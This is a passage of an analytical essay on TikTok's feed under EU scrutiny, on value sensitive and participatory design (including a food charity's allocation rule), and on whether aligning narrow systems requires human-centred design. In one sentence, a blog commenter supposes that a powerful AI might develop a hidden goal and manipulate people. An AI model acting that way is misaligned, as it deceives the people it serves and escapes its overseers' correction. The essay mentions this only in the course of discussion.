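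The Commission's findings are compatible with the earlier audit in which TikTok's feed drifted towards neutral content, because the two concern different subjects. According to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*, which draws on POLITICO's reporting, officials concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. A feed may behave differently with a subject people argue about than with one they watch alone when unhappy.

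TikTok had already tried to address the problem. In its 2025 risk report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company acknowledges that repeated viewing of some permitted content can harm well-being. TikTok calls this "Concentrated Content" and uses "dispersion models" to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. This is values engineering applied to sequences, so it answers one of the objections to classifiers that judge each item alone.

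Isola complains that the report gives no good evidence that dispersion works. It does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that the company adjusts its tolerance as it gets new information. TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium", citing, among other things, removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so these removals don't show whether someone is still getting one permitted video after another on the same theme.

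Even a direct test could mislead if it measured the wrong thing. Suppose that 20 of the next 100 videos in a feed are about weight loss. If TikTok spaces them out so that the user never sees two in a row, it would get a perfect score on a test that counts runs of similar videos, but the user would still see all 20. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* describes the Commission's objection in similar terms, as a failure to sufficiently reduce how often people see such content.

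TikTok may have better evidence than it has published. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review concerning Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This does not establish that the feed caused his death or that the changes would have prevented it. But an outsider would need a comparison between that group and everyone else to judge whether the safeguards worked.

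### Replacing viewing time with stated wishes

The Commission also found that TikTok's "not interested" button had too little effect. Officials told reporters that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The Society for Computers & Law explains that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something.

For example, suppose that each second a user spends watching weight-loss videos adds 0.01 to their score for that subject, and that tapping "not interested" subtracts 1. The user taps the button once, then watches four more such videos for 25 seconds each. The 100 seconds of viewing cancel out the tap. Users add viewing time with every video they watch, but they don't tap the button on most of them.

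The Commission's suggested changes include relying more on explicit preferences, disabling viewing time as a signal, making user controls easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly. This would change the objective of a short-video feed. It would also leave TikTok with much less data, and the ranker might depend more on likes, which are also a form of engagement. The official quoted by Mediafax also wanted explicit signals to count for more than likes.

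Letting users state their preferences should help people who have been trying and failing to avoid a subject. It would help less when someone with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos, because their request and their viewing time would both favour showing more of them. Protecting that person requires a judgement about their interests, which a preference button cannot provide. The Commission's findings on diversity partly address this problem, because a limit on repetition would apply whatever the user had asked for.

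Optional controls also reach few people, so the default ranking determines what nearly everyone sees. The DSA gives users the right to a feed that is not personalised, but one official said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. TikTok could reasonably conclude that people like personalised recommendations, but many may never have found the setting, or may want recommendations based on their interests without wanting the same subject for an hour.

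TikTok rejected the preliminary findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can contest the evidence or propose remedies. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has now accused TikTok of breaking EU rules in five cases without fining it. It closed one of them, about advertising, after TikTok agreed to make changes.

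Verfassungsblog questions the legality and purpose of the Commission's preliminary findings against Meta. The duties at issue are to assess risks and reduce them effectively, so the Commission has to show that this general obligation requires a specific redesign, such as turning off autoplay. It would face the same difficulty if it ordered TikTok to stop using viewing time. TikTok could argue that some other measure would reduce repetition just as well, and the Commission would need evidence about outcomes to answer it.

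A more specific law might settle part of this argument. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said their TikTok investigation had directly inspired the provision. Its effect would depend largely on how regulators interpreted "solely". A platform could add one survey question to its formula, give the answers 1% of the total weight and claim to comply, while barely changing the order of the videos. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare children's feeds before and after the change.

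## What human-centred design adds, and whether alignment requires it

Changing a feed's objective leaves most of the product unchanged. TikTok could give less weight to viewing time and still offer an endless series of short videos, some showing people who never agreed to appear. A team that used human-centred design from the start could question those features too, and might discover problems that nobody had thought to measure.

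### Value sensitive design applied to a video feed

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide design work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Designers move back and forth between these, because what they learn in one can change the others.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system affects, which of those people's values are at stake, and how to weigh values that conflict. A video feed's direct stakeholders include viewers, video makers and advertisers, and its indirect stakeholders include people who appear in the videos and the families of people who watch too much. Designers also have to define each value precisely enough to tell whether a design supports it. For example, Friedman and colleagues say that people give informed consent online only if they know the likely benefits and harms, understand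 them, are competent to decide, act voluntarily and have a clear chance to refuse. By this standard, viewers who have never found the setting for a non-personalised feed have not consented to a personalised one, even if they have never complained.

An empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys, observation and experiments to find out what people value and whether they act on it. In one of Friedman and colleagues' cases, researchers tested large screens that gave office workers a live view of a public plaza. The camera also filmed people crossing the plaza without their knowledge, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30. They asked people who had watched the screen some of the same questions. Men in the plaza were more likely than men who had watched the screen to worry about where the images might appear, while women in the two groups did not differ. If the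 researchers had asked only the screen's users, they would have underestimated how much men minded being filmed. A feed's designers could likewise question both viewers and people filmed by strangers.

In a technical investigation, designers examine how existing features help or hinder a value, or build new ones to support it. Friedman and colleagues describe UrbanSim, a simulation that helps planners compare ways a city might grow. Some residents cared about walkable neighbourhoods, but simulating walking requires a more detailed map than simulating car journeys. If the engineers had built a coarse map, planners could not have made up for the missing detail later by giving walking more weight. A feed has the same limitation if it keeps no record of who has objected to appearing in a video, because changing the weights could not then move those videos down.

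The investigations can also change how designers define a value. While redesigning how the Mozilla browser handled cookies, the small files that websites store on people's computers, researchers realised that constant requests for consent could make people agree without thinking. So they added "minimal distraction" to their criteria for informed consent. People would probably also answer without thinking if a feed asked after every video whether it had been worth watching.

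### A food charity's allocation rule

Designers who know what people value still have to turn those values into a formula. *Positive AI* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that value sensitive design lacks precise instructions for this step. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes one attempt at it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity.

The charity passes on surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. On a busy day a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. 20% of recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food may not go where people need it most.

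Over a year, the researchers worked with three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food did not take part because they knew little about how the service worked and the charity did not have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead.

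Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, size, local poverty, how recently they had received food, and several other respects. The researchers then fitted a formula to each person's answers:

utility = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is a feature of the match, such as travel time, and each β is the weight this participant seems to give it. The formula has the same form as X's ranking score, but its weights come from one person's judgements.

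Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished every individual session, ten thought the fitted formula represented them better and five preferred their own rule. One man's rule predicted 76% of his later answers and the formula predicted 90%, but he chose his rule because he thought policy should follow principles instead of case-by-case choices. One staff member gave more weight to travel time when comparing cases but more to poverty and income when writing rules, so the values that researchers find can depend on how they ask.

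Lee and colleagues combined the models using the Borda count. If there are m organisations, each model's first choice gets m − 1 points, its second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. Nearly all participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The table shows how this might work with three organisations if everyone in a group agreed.

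| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Shelter | School club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | School club | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | School club | Shelter | Pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | School club | Pantry |

The pantry gets 46 × 2 = 92 points, the school club 73 and the shelter 135. The shelter wins because no group ranks it last, even though the pantry has the most first-choice votes. In the real system, a dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final decision.

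The three staff members had about 15 votes each, while the eight people from recipient organisations had three each. Participants sensibly gave more weight to the staff, who knew the whole operation best, but this gave the most power to the people whose past decisions the charity was trying to improve.

### What changed in the allocations

The researchers ran the collective rule on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' actual choices.

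| Measure | Dispatchers | Collective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 if all organisations get the same, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule did better than the dispatchers on all four measures, but this does not show that participation made the difference. Choosing organisations at random was even more equal, with a Gini index of 32. Dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had recently given to, so almost any software that considered the whole list would have spread the food more widely. Random choice would not have favoured poorer areas, as the collective rule did, but an engineer could have given weight to poverty without consulting anyone.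 The test was also a simulation. It accounted for opening hours and which foods an organisation accepted, but dispatchers may know things that are not in the database, such as who would like a crate of peaches.

What the charity learned from participation is better evidence for it. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs just as much weight. One staff member concluded that she had mostly been hearing from people with complaints. An engineer relying on the staff's assumption could easily have given travel time too much weight.

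Participants also said that taking part made them trust the rule and the charity more. But one volunteer's trust in the charity fell when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. That may be a good result, since she learned something true about the organisation.

### Whether alignment is just human-centred computing

Supporters of human-centred design disagree about how much of the alignment problem it covers. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2021) that designers should increase people's control over technology instead of making machines more autonomous. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted software agents to take the initiative based on their users' interests, much as modern feeds do. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and direct. In the book, he proposes sound engineering with activity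 logs like an aircraft's flight recorder, managers who are committed to safety, and independent oversight.

User control, such as the sliders for re-ranking X feeds, doesn't help a stranger who appears in a video. Logs and independent oversight are more promising ways to protect that person. A feed can also do harm while its operator fully controls it, so limiting the feed's autonomy would solve only part of the problem.

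Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, makes the broader claim that the sensible kind of alignment, which tries to make AI systems respect people's intentions and values, is a type of human-centred computing. This field studies how people use technology and how to design it for them. For over 40 years, its researchers have asked who those people are, what they want, how stable their wants are and whether a technology is good for them. Gilbert suggests that we may not need the word "alignment".

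He also writes the argument as an equation, joking that he is trying to observe the norms of the field. At its centre is an AI system that minimises a total loss:

∫ L(AI, h) dh

Here h ranges over everything people want, and L measures how badly the system serves each want. The equation places all such systems within human-centred computing. But someone still has to choose L, which includes deciding how much a wish to see strangers humiliated should count. Gilbert's list of questions is more useful than his equation because it draws attention to these choices.

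Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, is more guarded. She thinks researchers in human-computer interaction can help machine learning researchers rethink their objectives, much as a consulting statistician might tell a client who wants the right technique for a messy dataset to collect different data instead. She expects human-computer interaction researchers to be less useful for narrower tasks, such as designing the questions that ask people which of two answers they prefer. Machine learning researchers can often do these alone, or learn from fields such as psychophysics, which studies how people respond to stimuli.

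One commenter objected that alignment is broader than human-computer interaction. A powerful AI system might develop a hidden goal and manipulate people to achieve it, and the commenter could not see how a better user interface would help. Hullman replied that human-computer interaction covers much more than interfaces, but agreed that it would not solve many of the problems that machine learning researchers call alignment.

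For narrow systems, Hullman's view seems closest to the truth. People who understood patients' circumstances could have told the makers of the health-care algorithm that costs were the wrong target. But engineers would have to test a ranker to discover that it had wrongly learned to favour long videos, because interviews could not reveal this.

### Alignment as a continuing process

Good design work done before launch can also go out of date. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. The process involves expressing abstract values, putting them into practice in different settings, and balancing the demands of groups that disagree. Most narrow systems are less autonomous than the agents in that definition, but their users,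 data and weights change, so they need repeated checks too.

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, want users to do more of this work while using a system. They asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep diaries of times when a response did not fit the situation. In workshops, the participants then discussed which values had been at risk and how they would like to respond. The participants had mostly noticed unexpected answers and failed tasks rather than abstract ethical violations. Their ideas for responding included adjusting the model with sliders and deliberately not using it.

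The participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, and nobody tested whether their ideas would work. The approach also depends on people being able to see what the system does. Someone using a chatbot can record a bad answer in a diary, but a patient whom the health-care algorithm passed over had nothing to record. A viewer can also stop using a system by closing the app, but someone who appears in a video doesn't have that option.

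### Whether human-centred design is necessary

Engineers can build a good chess engine without interviewing any chess players, because its metric, winning, captures the whole purpose. A defender of human-centred design could reply that somebody still had to judge that winning was what the players wanted, and a beginner may want something else.

This reply supports only a weak version of the claim that alignment requires human-centred design. In this version, someone who understands the people affected must judge that the objective serves them well enough, and must reconsider that judgement when the system's use changes. The chess engine is a counterexample to the strong version, which is that a narrow system can be aligned only if its designers involve the people it affects from the start, test the system with them and revise it.

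Even the weak version is not strictly true if alignment depends on how a system behaves. A company could choose a metric purely for revenue and, by luck, serve everyone well, but it would have no good reason to believe it had. The weak version is therefore better understood as the claim that, to know a system is aligned, an operator needs evidence about people that does not come from the metric.

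Some systems need much more than this minimum. When 412 Food Rescue chooses between a nearby pantry and a poorer one five miles further away, no measurement can determine how many extra miles are worth driving. An engineer could pick a number, but volunteers might refuse to drive that far, and recipient organisations might think the result unfair. Involving people matters more when they have to live with a compromise, when the metric omits much of what they care about, or when they cannot see and correct mistakes. Software that allocates food or medical care may meet all of these conditions, whereas a spam filter meets few.

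### Whether it is sufficient

A company can care about people and still choose a bad metric. Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 partly to improve well-being, but its own researchers found that the new formula rewarded outrage. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend human-centred design for AI systems meant to promote well-being, but they acknowledge that well-being is hard to optimise. It has many dimensions, and changes in it are difficult to trace to any one product feature. It also changes slowly, while engineers can update a ranker quickly. If a platform measures well-being every three months and retrains its ranker every day, about 90 versions will run between surveys, and the platform could not tell from the surveys which of them had made people happier.

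Companies can also use user research to increase engagement. Suppose viewers say that choosing the next video is tiresome, so designers add autoplay. Viewers like it in tests and watch for longer, but many may later regret the extra time. Friedman and colleagues distinguish usability from ethical values. They cite an imagined system that asks people applying for unemployment benefit many personal questions, then checks the answers for signs of fraud. Applicants might find it easy to use and still object to the invasion of privacy.

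Value sensitive design deals with this problem better because it requires designers to ask about privacy and people who are not users. But those people may be hard to reach, so designers often rely on representatives. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of how a city oversees its algorithms, included ombudsmen and civil society groups because they protect citizens from administrative harm. These representatives have seen many cases and know how public services fail, but they can still be wrong about what people want, as the food charity's staff were about volunteers they worked with regularly.

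Involving the right people may achieve little if they have no power over the outcome, because an operator could run excellent workshops with them and then ignore what it learned. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes participatory work on AI as highly varied and lacking shared principles. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the word "participatory" whether people chose a system's objective or only commented on a finished design. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, observe that the governance of new technologies is often top-down and informally enforced, and that marginalised communities have little power to address harms until after they happen.

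### How little direct evidence there is

A fair test of human-centred design would give two teams the same purpose, budget and data. One team would start from the people affected and the other from a metric, and independent evaluators would compare how well the two systems served everyone. Such comparisons seem to be very rare. Lee and colleagues compared their rule with human dispatchers and random choice, but not with a rule that engineers had written alone. UrbanSim's developers compared its forecasts with what had happened in one part of Oregon, but this tested the system's accuracy, not the benefits of their design method.

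One commenter on Hullman's post suggests that this evidence is lacking because teams that study users from the beginning are less likely to misunderstand the problem, so they seldom produce the spectacular failures that would show what the method prevents. The commenter's example is software for health experts who work with data on disease outbreaks. Its designers first planned to display statistical uncertainty, but learned that the experts worried more about differences in data quality between places. The benefit is plausible, but nobody built the original version to see how much worse it would have been.

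The food charity's records would allow a partial test with little work. An engineer could set weights for the same features without seeing the participants' answers, then run that rule on the same 1,760 donations. People who rely on the food could compare the two sets of allocations without knowing which rule produced which. If they had no preference, the case for participation would rest mainly on trust and on people's right to a say, which may still be good reasons.

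### A different product, or none

Designers who have not yet chosen a product have more options than an operator that can only change a system's objective. Shneiderman gives the example of older people who need help with the dishes. Conventional AI research might lead to a robot that clears the table and loads a dishwasher in the kitchen. He would prefer a small dishwasher built into the table or placed beside it, so people could slide in their own plates. Engineers could keep improving the robot's objective without arriving at this design.

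Designers can also change what surrounds an algorithm. For a video service such as Netflix, van der Maden and colleagues suggest changing autoplay, giving the board measures beyond engagement and growth, or starting a club where people watch together. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes Turkopticon, a tool that lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk evaluate their employers. A better algorithm might have matched these workers with tasks more efficiently, but they would still have known little about who was offering the work.

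Sometimes the best decision is not to build the system. Friedman and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that technologists ask how to make things safe when an ordinary person might ask, "Do we need these things?" An operator can withdraw a system after launch, but by then it has spent money on the system, and its staff and customers may depend on it. People may also refuse to take part in the design, which *Power to the People?* recognises as a possible form of participation. Designers should interpret absence carefully, since people who stay away from a workshop may object to the project or may have to work.

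Human-centred design can be expensive. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour for four or five sessions of about an hour, which probably came to less than $1,000. The larger cost was a year of work by a team of researchers, and eight of the 23 participants still dropped out. A global feed would need far more participants, speaking many languages, to represent the people it affects. Hullman expects collaboration between the two fields to be slow and messy, while AI research is moving faster than ever. The operator pays for this work, but many of the benefits go to people who are not its customers, so a competitor that skips it can launch sooner and more cheaply.

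Delay can also harm the people the designers want to help. While the researchers were developing the new rule, dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue still had to choose recipients by hand, and most of the food still went to a minority of organisations.
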